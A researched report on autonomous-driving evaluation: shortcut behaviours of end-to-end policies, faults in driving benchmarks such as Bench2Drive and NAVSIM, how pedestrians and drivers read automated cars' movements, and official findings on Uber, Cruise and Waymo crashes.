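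*Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* compared two versions of a policy called TransFuser on routes about 1.5 kilometres long. One received target points and the other only commands such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84 per cent of the route on average and never strayed far from it, while the other completed 56 per cent. The first version appeared to solve the problem of compounding errors because it corrected its position at every target point, so it depended on map data that it supposedly did not need.

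The shortcut showed when the researchers forced the car out of its lane. The policy then steered straight for the nearest target point. If that point lay beyond a bend, the car cut the corner and drove into the opposing lane. In one such case, the policy's own map of the road was quite accurate, so the policy had detected the bend but did not use it properly in planning.

TransFuser averaged its features over the whole scene before planning, which discards much of the information about where things are. A version that kept this information completed 93 per cent of the route and hit about half as many fixed objects. But Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, still found the shortcut in TransFuser++, a later version with the improved design. If the target point was far away or behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout, the model failed to plan a coherent path. If the point was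 in the next lane, the car swerved towards it regardless of the traffic there. Both failures occurred in clear weather on open roads with few other vehicles.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest two causes. A single point does not specify how to reach it, for example when to change lanes, so the network can easily default to heading straight for it. The network also received the point only after it had processed the scene, which gave the point too much influence. They supplied the point earlier, along with the previous and next points. On Longest6, a CARLA benchmark with two-kilometre routes and reactive traffic, the driving score rose from 34 to 42. However, the car now left its route more often, because it no longer steered sharply back to the target points after drifting away. Heading straight for the points had caused dangerous swerves, but it had also hidden the policy's difficulty in recovering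 from its own errors.

### When the benchmark does the steering

Bench2Drive's own software can take the same shortcut of steering towards the target point. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that the standard controller, which turns a policy's planned path into steering, also calculates the steering angle towards the target point. It uses that angle instead of the policy's own whenever the target-point angle is smaller or the car is far off its planned path. In some scenarios, this happened in more than half of all frames.

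Two well-known policies, UniAD and VAD, were tested on ten Bench2Drive routes with and without this replacement. Without it, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8 and its success rate fell from 30 per cent to zero. VAD's score hardly changed, at 52.4 and 52.5. A car built for comparison, which ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the target point, scored 48.6, within five points of both policies under the standard rules. The result shows that a car can get a respectable score without detecting anything, although ten routes are a small sample and only two of the eight policies in the audit use the standard controller.

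The benchmark also placed the target points at a different distance from the one used in training. UniAD was trained with points about 5 metres ahead, but in the test they were typically 65 metres ahead. Matching the training distance raised UniAD's score to 26.1 and VAD's to 59.3, so some of their failures came from the test setup.

Bench2Drive's comfort score had a simpler fault. It divides the drive into one-second segments and checks each for harsh movements, so every second a car spends stuck counts as comfortable. Across eight policies, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent standing still. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the calculation and measured comfort by distance instead of time, the correlation fell to 0.06.

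Bench2Drive also tests policies in towns that appear in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues' best policy scored 95 there, close to the expert's 97. They then tried a harder benchmark in one CARLA town, where each route is about 12 kilometres long and has roughly 100 events. The policy's distance-adjusted driving score was 14.7 when the training data included the town and 4.0 when it did not. The rule-based expert that TransFuser++ had imitated scored 58.5.

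### Scores from replayed traffic

Bench2Drive's traffic at least reacts. NAVSIM, the benchmark where a planner without current camera images had performed almost as well as one with them, normally replays recorded traffic. In NAVSIM's first version, the planner makes one four-second plan and never revises it, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies that version as an open-loop test. The second version adds artificial images from positions near the end of the first plan to test whether the planner can recover, but it still does not let the planner drive continuously.

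A replay cannot test interaction. A car that cuts in closely ahead of another vehicle may receive no penalty, although a real driver might have had to brake hard or swerve. The car can also be penalised for sensible behaviour. If it waits a little longer than the human driver did, a recorded vehicle behind may drive into it.

NAVSIM's original score is

*N* × *A* × (5*T* + 2*C* + 5*P*) / 12.

*N* stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, *A* for staying on the drivable area, *T* for keeping a safe time gap, *C* for comfort and *P* for progress. An at-fault collision makes the whole score zero because *N* multiplies everything else.

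Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results to find out whether open-loop scores predict performance on Bench2Drive. Distance from the human path did not predict it. Among seven systems, UniAD had the smallest distance error but the second-lowest driving score. The NAVSIM score was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks ranked the systems in the same order.

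The collision part of the NAVSIM score was a weaker predictor (0.45) than progress (0.83), partly because all eight systems had nearly perfect collision values. SafeDrive had the best values for collisions, drivable area and time gap, and came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to excessive caution. A car that hesitates loses little in four seconds, but on a longer route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. They did not test this explanation. The comparison also covers only eight systems, and repeating a run on Bench2Drive can change a score by about five points.

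NAVSIM can also fail for technical reasons. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a planner called Ignore-All that drives straight ahead without any information about the route or other road users. On 12,146 scenes in NAVSIM's second version, with simulated traffic that reacts to the car, it scored 79.6, while the recorded human driving scored 74.0. It also outscored the human driving when the other vehicles only replayed their recorded movements, so traffic making way for it does not explain its lead.

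The cause was the way NAVSIM estimates the car's speed from a series of positions, which it does when simulating both the planned path and the human one. With one combination of software libraries, this estimate became unstable. In one case it gave a starting speed of −491 metres per second when the correct value was about 12.5. The simulated cars then ended up kilometres from the road.

This would normally produce a very low score, but NAVSIM does not penalise a planner for breaking a rule if the human driver broke it too. The exemption is there because a human may have to cross a line to pass a parked van. Here, the faulty calculation had placed the human driver off the road in almost every scene, so NAVSIM did not penalise Ignore-All for being off the road either. With a stable calculation, the human driving scored 88.9 and Ignore-All 13.3.

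Wei and colleagues confirmed the fault only in this software setup. Published results rarely list the libraries used, so nobody can tell how many rankings the fault affected. Running a planner that ignores other road users is still an easy way to check any benchmark. If that planner beats human drivers, the benchmark cannot measure how well a car responds to traffic.

### Streets rebuilt from recordings

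Newer simulators use neural networks to rebuild real streets from sensor recordings. They can render what the cameras would show if the car left the recorded path, so the policy can drive in a closed loop through realistic images. The other road users may still follow the recording, as they do in the 2026 challenge on AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator of this kind. That challenge therefore tests whether a car can stay on its route and avoid obstacles, but not whether it can negotiate with another driver.

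In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AlpaSim to adapt openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system used on real roads. Openpilot keeps the car in its lane and follows the vehicle ahead, but cannot turn at junctions. They tested it on 433 scenes. A drive scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least 4 metres from its route. Otherwise, it scored up to 1, depending on its progress.

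| Version of openpilot | Average score | Scenes scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.377 | 247 |
| With route information, trained on human recordings | 0.766 | 91 |
| Also trained on its own simulated driving | 0.907 | 35 |

Much of the initial failure occurred because the released model has no input for a route. The last step used a form of DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations that a policy reaches by itself. Here the expert was a program with access to the map, which showed the car how to get back on course. Without these corrections in the final training, the score fell by 0.117, almost back to the level reached with human recordings. The researchers changed only 5 per cent of the model's parameters, and the whole process took about 34 hours on a single graphics processor.

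Collisions with the vehicle ahead occurred in about 15 scenes both before and after the training on simulated driving, which had corrected only the steering. A separate rule limits the car's speed according to the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead, and without it there were 76 such collisions. The learned policy had become much better at staying on the road, but its safety in traffic still depended on this hand-written rule.

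Gao and colleagues also ran other planners on the same scenes. DrivoR, which had come close to human drivers on NAVSIM, scored 0.349 and failed half the scenes. But it had never trained on AlpaSim's rendered images, and Gao and colleagues caution that such results reflect the unfamiliar images as much as the planner's quality. On Odyssey, another benchmark of rebuilt streets with replayed traffic, the adapted openpilot scored 49.4 and the released version scored 11.2. However, the training recordings overlapped with 68 of Odyssey's 100 routes.

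### Whether larger systems would fail too

Some of these failures probably occur because the models are small and trained on little data. Nguyen and colleagues trained their best policy on 73 hours of simulated driving, and a fleet of 100 commercial cars could record that much real driving in less than an hour. A large fleet encounters many kinds of roadworks, so a policy trained on its data is less likely to depend on a particular row of cones. Commercial cars may also have separate safety checks that stop the car for a wall even if the learned planner does not.

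Wang and colleagues describe evidence from Waymo that supports the objection. Baniodeh and colleagues (2025) found that, within one family of models, the rate of failures in closed-loop simulation follows a power law as data and computing power grow:

failure rate = *aC*ᵇ + *K*.

*C* is the amount of computation and *b* is negative, so larger models fail less often. *K* is the rate that would remain however large the model became. The relationship does not hold across different model designs, so it cannot predict how a commercial system would compare with the policies in Fail2Drive. An average failure rate also does not show which failures remain, and unusual obstacles could cause a growing share of them.

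Other results suggest that size alone is not enough. SimLingo builds on a vision-language model trained on a vast range of images, yet its success rate fell more than that of TransFuser++, which does not build on such a model. Nguyen and colleagues also improved a policy without adding data or changing its design. The policy had learned from the demonstrations of an expert that reacted to pedestrians hidden from the car's sensors and used exact speeds that the car could only estimate. More demonstrations from that expert would have had the same mismatch. When the researchers limited the expert to roughly what the car could detect, the policy's score on Longest6 rose from 22.5 to 34.1.

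Openpilot's image-processing network had learned from a large amount of real driving, and a small amount of further training prevented most of its failures. But that training worked by exposing the policy to its own steering errors, which no amount of ordinary human driving would have contained. A commercial fleet can collect more of the situations its cars already meet, but a fully blocked road or a group of people walking in the lane will remain rare in its recordings unless engineers look for such scenes or create them.

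## How drivers and pedestrians respond to cars that behave unexpectedly

People on a real street watch a car and act on what they expect it to do next, whereas simulated road users follow a program or a recording. A self-driving car can obey every traffic rule and still mislead people, because drivers communicate much through how their cars move.

### What a car's movement communicates

Drivers slow well before a crossing to show a waiting pedestrian that she can go, creep forward at a junction to claim the next turn, and hang back in a queue to let in a car from a side street. They can also make eye contact or wave. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* points out that when the driver's seat is empty, a pedestrian in an unclear situation can rely only on the vehicle's movement, such as its acceleration, braking and distance.

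Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, has studied for years how drivers signal to one another. In *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*, an article in The Conversation, he and his colleagues write that drivers combine gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping to make and accept offers, ask for room or show that they are in a hurry.

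A car may slow to let a pedestrian cross or because the traffic ahead is slowing. *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) describes a virtual-reality experiment built around this ambiguity. A pedestrian who thinks a car slowing for a queue is giving way to her may step out just as the queue moves off.

An automated car can mislead people without breaking a rule. It may brake early for a man waiting at the kerb for a friend, leaving him unsure whether he is supposed to cross. It may keep a long safety gap that a driver in the next lane takes as an invitation to move in. At an American four-way stop, drivers normally go in order of arrival. Brown says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that self-driving cars stop there and take a very long time to set off. Sometimes they then start at the same moment as another car and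 stop again. Human drivers react to very small movements, so they may take the long pause as an offer to go first.

### Recordings of cars that halt

Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen examined such moments in *The Halting Problem* (2023). According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), they analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, filmed by enthusiasts testing the cars. They studied individual sequences in depth and did not try to count how often each problem occurred.

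In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. As a self-driving car approaches and slows, the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway, as a safety measure, and stays there for 11 seconds. The family takes this as permission and starts to cross, but the car starts moving at the same time, and they jump back onto the pavement. The passenger in the back seat rolls down the window and apologises for the car.

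*Walking with Robots* (2026) describes how a self-driving car that halts confuses other people as well as blocking the road. They cannot tell whether it is giving way to them, and each small movement can start the confusion again. Brown and his colleagues found that cars halted in ordinary situations, such as when another driver was slow to enter a four-way stop or someone had slightly misplaced a traffic cone.

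Hannah Pelikan, who works with Brown, rode self-driving shuttle buses over a long period and filmed them from several angles. She argues that traffic has no "time-out mode", so a vehicle that stops because its software is uncertain still affects everyone around it. An engineer who treats stopping as neutral will overlook the trouble it causes behind and beside the vehicle. If people make room for the bus, it should accelerate quickly and use the space.

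Residents of San Francisco complained about the same behaviour. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes one who saw a robotaxi stop in the middle of an intersection and drivers honk at it, unaware that nobody was at the wheel. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists a complaint from the city's transport agency that robotaxis had repeatedly made unplanned stops in travel lanes and blocked buses and streetcars. People who complain are not a representative sample, and people who upload videos may prefer strange moments. The recordings and complaints from 2023 also involve software that developers have since changed.

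None of this material shows which cue made a car stop. The car that stopped for the family may not have detected their waving hands. Its software may have detected them but not learned what waving means, or a fixed safety rule may have kept the car still until the family moved away. Brown and his colleagues suspect that the software's categories are too coarse, because a system that labels everyone "pedestrian" cannot distinguish a person marching in a demonstration from one running for a bus. That is plausible, but footage of the car's behaviour cannot confirm it. In Kenny and colleagues' tests, even an experienced driver inside the car twice guessed wrong about why it had stopped.

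### Field trials with a hidden driver

Brown's videos show the effect of odd movement. To test whether the empty seat alone affects people, researchers have used ordinary cars with hidden drivers. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) dressed the driver in a car-seat costume, trained the driver to imitate an automated system, and observed 67 people who met the car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle.

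The results of such trials appear to conflict. According to *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020), Rothenbücher's team and one other found that people crossed in much the same way whether or not they could see a driver, while a third team found that people felt less comfortable without one. In a later trial with 130 people, reported in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020), pedestrians in the Netherlands did change their behaviour.

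Part of the disagreement may come from what each team measured. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) summarises one trial in which most pedestrians relied only on the vehicle's movement to decide when to cross, although 80 per cent of those interviewed had noticed that the driver was missing. In another trial, where researchers fitted a dummy steering wheel and hid the real one, many pedestrians said they would not cross in front of a driverless car because nobody could confirm having seen them. A person can feel uneasy and say she would wait, yet still cross once the car has clearly stopped.

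The review *eHMI* reports a street test in which every pedestrian crossed without hesitation in front of a car fitted with a fake lidar. However, the test took place just after a roundabout, and the researchers judged reactions only from video recordings. Hidden-driver trials also use low speeds for safety, which gives people plenty of time.

A more basic limit of the method is that a person is still driving, and even a driver who imitates a machine can notice a hesitant pedestrian and brake differently for her. The trials therefore suggest that many people manage without a visible driver when the car moves as they expect, but they give little evidence of how people respond to a car that stops for 11 seconds and then sets off as they step out.

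### Crossing decisions in virtual reality

Virtual reality headsets let researchers vary a car's movement precisely without risking injury to pedestrians in a collision. *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019) tested whether a car could communicate with pedestrians through its motion alone. Twenty-two people from the Boston area made 328 attempts to cross a street. Excluding those in which the car's movement was meant to discourage crossing, participants crossed successfully at most of the remaining 263 opportunities.

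That success is less impressive than it sounds, because the approaching car was eight seconds away and the researchers had encouraged participants to cross if they could. At a normal walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers about 11 metres in that time, enough to cross three lanes. After each attempt, the researchers asked whether the car had seemed to react to the participant. If a pedestrian thinks a car that slows for her was slowing anyway, the slowing has not worked as a signal to her, at least consciously.

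*Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* tested how 30 participants responded to defensive, normal and aggressive driving at crossings with and without traffic lights. Driving style and the presence of a light both affected how much participants trusted the car, and the effect of driving style depended on whether there was a light. This may be because a signal gives pedestrians something else to rely on. Trust correlated strongly with where participants looked and how close they let the car come.

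The groups in these studies are small and sometimes young. The 30 people who walked on a treadmill in *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior* had an average age of 22.5. An older person who crosses more slowly needs a clearer signal. People wearing a headset may also accept gaps in traffic that they would refuse on a street.

### Displays on the outside of the car

If a car's movement is ambiguous, a display could show what the car will do next. Waymo (2024) uses simple icons on the dome that holds the roof lidar to tell pedestrians that the car is giving way. Researchers have also tried light bands, flashing headlights, faces and text.

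In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) studied how pedestrians responded to a car with a hidden driver on the University of Nottingham's campus. The car had one of three prototype displays on its front, some with expressive eyes or a face and short pieces of text. The researchers filmed 520 pedestrians in more than 10 hours of video and collected 64 survey responses. Pedestrians trusted some designs more than others (University of Nottingham, 2023). Trust in a display is useful only if the car then does what the display indicates, because a friendly face could encourage someone to step out in front of a car that has not detected them.

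Pedestrians also have to learn what a new signal means. *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* describes an experiment in a Gothenburg parking garage, where an automated car used lights for messages such as "I'm about to yield". Before the eight encounters that produced the data, each participant had nine practice encounters, which a pedestrian meeting a robotaxi for the first time would not have had.

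*The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* questions whether cars need explicit displays, since their movement already communicates. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites a study in which a display and slow driving both made pedestrians more willing to cross, but notes that they never crossed in front of the vehicle. When several people are waiting, an icon that means "I am giving way" also doesn't show which of them it is meant for. They can all see a car brake early and smoothly, and they need no explanation to understand it, so a display seems more useful for supplementing clear movement than for compensating for confusing movement.

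### People who take advantage of a cautious car

Clear signals can create a different problem, because people learn that they can walk in front of a car that always gives way, and in a busy street it may hardly move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested a solution from game theory in which the car usually, but not always, gives way.

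Their model divides the paths of the car and the pedestrian into boxes that lead to a shared crossing point. On every turn, each chooses to move one box (slow) or two (fast). Moving slowly loses time, but if neither slows down, they meet at the crossing point and both receive a much larger penalty, also measured in seconds. The model calculates the best strategy for each by working backwards from the crossing point. As they approach, each becomes more likely to give way, but a small chance always remains that neither will, which gives the pedestrian a reason not to push ahead every time.

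The penalty assigned to a collision determines how much risk a pedestrian should accept. If a collision is as bad as losing 3 seconds, she should accept up to a one-in-three chance of it to save one second. If it is as bad as losing a million seconds, she should accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance.

Soni and Fox had 27 people each make 20 crossings in front of a small automated vehicle. For safety, they limited its speed to 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to step on every floor tile, which slowed them to match. The researchers recorded 572 moments at which a pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to meet. The pedestrian went first after 57 per cent of these. Pedestrians behaved as if avoiding a collision were worth only 3 seconds of their time.

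Nobody values a real collision so little, and Soni and Fox suggest that participants were mostly avoiding an uncomfortable closeness to the vehicle. At that speed, they had little else to fear. A person on board could also cut the power at any time and did so three times. The participants involved said that they had deliberately tested this safeguard and would not have been so aggressive without it. Knowing that the car would stop did encourage them to act aggressively, although that guarantee came from a human operator and not from the car's software.

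Evidence from cities with robotaxi services is less controlled. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) reports interviews with 18 robotaxi users. One said that the car did not dare to compete for lanes, so other drivers cut in front of it and it then drove very slowly. Another complained that it kept braking hard when other cars changed lanes or overtook. The passengers could see drivers cutting in but had to guess why, and drivers also cut in front of cautious human drivers. Still, their accounts suggest how caution can increase risk, because each time a driver cuts in, the robotaxi may brake in front of someone else.

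### Sudden braking and the driver behind

Suppose two cars are travelling at 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h), with the second 1.5 seconds, or 20.85 metres, behind the first. The first car brakes at 7 m/s² for something the driver behind cannot see, and she then brakes at 6 m/s².

A car that brakes at a rate *a* from speed *v* travels *v*²/2*a* before it stops. The leader needs 13.80 metres and the follower 16.10, plus the distance she travels before she starts to brake. If *h* is the time gap and *t* her reaction time, the space left between the cars is

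*vh* + *v*²/2*a*(leader) − *vt* − *v*²/2*a*(follower).

With a reaction time of 1.0 second, the driver stops about 4.6 metres short of the stopped car (20.85 + 13.80 − 13.90 − 16.10). With 1.5 seconds, she would need another 2.3 metres and hits the car at about 19 km/h. To avoid a collision, she has to react within about 1.33 seconds.

When a car brakes for no visible reason, the driver behind may react so late that she uses up the gap she left for stopping. If a ball rolls into the road, she sees it too and may lift her foot from the accelerator before the brake lights come on. On a road that looks clear, she has no reason to prepare. Ordinary brake lights do not show how hard a car is braking, and they usually mean that it is slowing a little, so she may not respond fully until the gap is obviously closing. She may also look past the car for a reason and lose more time when she finds none.

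The driver behind could have avoided the crash by following at 2 seconds instead of 1.5. The leading car could also have prevented it by braking at 3.5 m/s², which would have left her more than 11 metres to spare even with the slower reaction. Hard braking is worth this risk if there is a child in the road, including one that the car's lidar detects but the driver behind cannot see, but not if there is nothing there.

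Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 serious crashes. In more than half of them, another vehicle hit the robotaxi from behind. The review finds a couple of crashes that may have followed phantom braking. In one, the car had stopped because of a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed. In another, the car started to move, stopped again and turned on its hazard lights, and Waymo gave no reason. The review does not give the other drivers' reaction times, so we can only guess how much surprise contributed.

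### Whether cars should drive like people

One way for self-driving cars to avoid surprising people is to drive as they do. Emuna, Borowsky and Biess (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human-Like Driving Policies in Collision Avoidance Tasks*, argue that drivers must anticipate each other, so unexpected behaviour can cause conflicts. They rejected two of four human drivers for having trouble staying in lane and chose one of the others as the expert. Their experiment shows that a policy can reproduce a person's speed and position in the lane. It does not show that this makes traffic safer, because the simulated road had obstacles but no other drivers to surprise.

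Human driving also includes speeding, rolling stops and failing to give way, and imitation learning does not separate these dangerous habits from the ones that help others predict the car. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes a compromise at the self-driving truck company Aurora. The system proposes many manoeuvres and ranks them by how likely an expert human driver would be to choose them, which should make the truck predictable. Engineers add fixed limits, such as never leaving the roadway, and rules for cases too rare for the recordings to cover, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way on a motorway. Bagnell was writing for the company and gives no measurements of how other drivers respond.

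The roboticist Alexandre Alahi says in EPFL's *When self-driving cars become socially intelligent* that every city has its own driving customs and ways of walking and cycling. A car that has learned in one city when to move into a gap in traffic may seem too aggressive or too cautious in another.

At pedestrian crossings, the law and local habit can conflict. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that the journalist Geoffrey Fowler stepped onto a marked crosswalk in San Francisco and waited to see whether approaching Waymo cars would stop. They drove past more than a dozen times. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks*, Waymo said that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, including forward motion, and might not stop if the cars beside them don't. Fowler may have sent the wrong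 signal by standing still while he waited to see what the cars would do. He replied that California law requires cars to stop. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed and suggested that the robotaxis could stop conspicuously instead of following drivers who don't.

Waymo has since made its cars more assertive. In June 2025, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) relayed a newspaper's observation that the cars had begun to roll forward when a pedestrian had almost cleared the crosswalk. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick of Waymo said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because passive ones disrupt traffic. They will now cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. A regular passenger who had once been stuck for several minutes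 behind a double-parked car said the robotaxis now handled downtown as well as an Uber driver.

Other changes are harder to defend. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn, and a San Francisco resident had heard from a friend about one rolling through a stop. Waymo says its cars are designed to stop completely, and Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents. It is therefore unclear from these accounts whether engineers chose the behaviour, the model learned it from human driving, or it was a mistake.

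Much of the benefit of driving like a human comes from timing, which seldom requires breaking a rule. A car can slow early for a pedestrian, wait until she is clear and leave promptly, all within the law. A stopped delivery truck is a harder case, because a car that never crosses the centre line may block the street. But letting the car pass the truck when the road is clear doesn't justify copying rolling stops, which save a few seconds and leave less time to notice someone on foot.

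People who are used to how self-driving cars behave can be surprised even when the cars start to drive more like humans. While Marc Schreiber, a San Francisco resident, was on a crosswalk, a Waymo car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. Many human drivers do the same, but he had come to expect a Waymo car to wait.

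## What crash and incident investigations have found

Official investigators can obtain a self-driving car's record of what it detected, predicted and planned, while a bystander can only guess why it did something odd. In the United States, two agencies do most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of accidents and makes non-binding recommendations. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, opens inquiries that can lead to recalls. For a self-driving car, a recall usually means a software update, which the operator has often installed before it files the recall report.

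NHTSA publishes these reports, but the operators write them. The form has a field for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left blank or marked "not reported" in six reports between February 2024 and July 2026. Waymo partly explains the defects in its descriptions of them, but it seldom states what in the sensor data the software responded to.

### A woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road with street lighting in Tempe, Arizona, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system and a human operator at the wheel. The NTSB's final report used the car's data to reconstruct how the system had classified Herzberg and where it had predicted she would go.

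| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Standing still or along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
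| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Uber's car detected the pedestrian early enough to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres from her and travelling at about 20 metres per second. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Even within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres.

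The system predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. But it discarded the previous positions whenever the classification changed. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each new label the system treated her as a new object with no known movement. When a label lasted long enough to calculate a path, the system used the typical goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane instead of crossing it.

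The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their movement if their classification stayed the same. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

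The system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg, and in such cases the design allowed only a gradual slowdown and a warning sound. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own emergency braking. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact.

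Rane and colleagues cited this crash as a mismatch between human and machine concepts, and the changing labels partly support them. A classifier trained mostly on separate pedestrians and cyclists might well have trouble with a person walking beside a bicycle. But the NTSB did not determine which features produced each label, and the labels alone did not cause the crash. Engineers had designed the system to discard an object's movement history and delay braking. If the system had kept the pedestrian's movement history, it could have predicted that she would enter the lane, however it classified her. Uber later changed both design choices.

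### A bus in two sections and a pedestrian under the car

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, described in a filing with NHTSA how one of its cars hit an articulated bus in March 2023. The system first detected both sections of the bus. The bus then moved so that its rear section hid the front one, and slowed just ahead of the car. The system predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and the rear would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph (16 km/h), according to The Robot Report.

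The explanation Cummings relayed was that the car misjudged where the bus was, but according to the filing it misjudged where the bus was going. In both versions, the car gave more weight to an assumption about the whole bus than to evidence about the part directly in front of it. Someone driving behind the bus would brake because its back was getting closer, without working out what the front was doing.

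The car therefore relied on something a driver would not use, but it is unclear whether the system learned to treat the bus this way or engineers programmed it to. Cruise said this was its only crash of the kind (Claims Journal, 2023). But it had already updated 80 cars after a crash in June 2022 that injured two people, and NHTSA said the software before that update could "incorrectly predict" an oncoming vehicle's path.

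In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her. The system misjudged the impact and moved forward instead of staying stopped, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres). In NHTSA's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 vehicles, Cruise names the collision detection subsystem as the defective part.

A human driver who had just run someone over would know that the person might still be under the car. The system evidently did not represent that possibility, or gave it too little weight. This situation almost never occurs in ordinary driving, so a learned component would have had few examples to learn from, but a fixed rule for what to do after a collision could have failed in the same way. TechCrunch (2024) reports that Cruise executives withheld key details from regulators and that the company lost its permits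 to operate in California. The withholding is a reason to be careful with any explanation that comes only from an operator.

### A towed pickup, a pole and a row of cones

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The tow truck was driving in the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane beside it. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars were moving only slightly faster than the pickup, and nobody was hurt, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

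Waymo (2024) attributed the crashes to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, which led the system to predict the pickup's movement incorrectly. A vehicle usually moves in the direction it faces. If the system relied on that cue here, it may have predicted that the pickup would leave the lane, though Waymo has not published the prediction. A human driver would see the tow truck and know that the pickup had to follow it. Waymo put part of the blame on improper towing (Quartz, 2024), but a self-driving car has to avoid badly towed vehicles too.

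Cusipuma and colleagues' results had suggested that self-driving cars could make the same mistakes, and the second crash is an example. But shared software also makes mistakes easier to fix, and Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles within about a month.

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph (13 km/h) while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. The poles stood level with the road instead of behind a kerb, as The Robot Report describes. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) gives four conditions for such a collision:

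- the map contained no hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface;
- the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score";
- the pole stood in the car's intended path, for example while the car was pulling over;
- there was nothing else near the pole that the car would avoid.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how harmful hitting an object would be, so that a car can drive over a paper bag but not over a rock. To a person, a utility pole is obviously solid. The conditions also suggest how the error could go unnoticed, since a mapped kerb or a bin beside each pole could keep a car safely away from thousands of poles, even if the system treated the poles themselves as harmless. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024) suggests that the car could probably have driven safely down the middle of the alley, and asks how the low score got through peer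 review, simulation and road testing.

Waymo's next recall followed 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused injuries. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes them to how the system detected the barriers or how it responded. That covers almost every possible cause, and a chain is thin enough for a sensor or a person to overlook easily, so these collisions are very weak evidence about the cues the system had learned.

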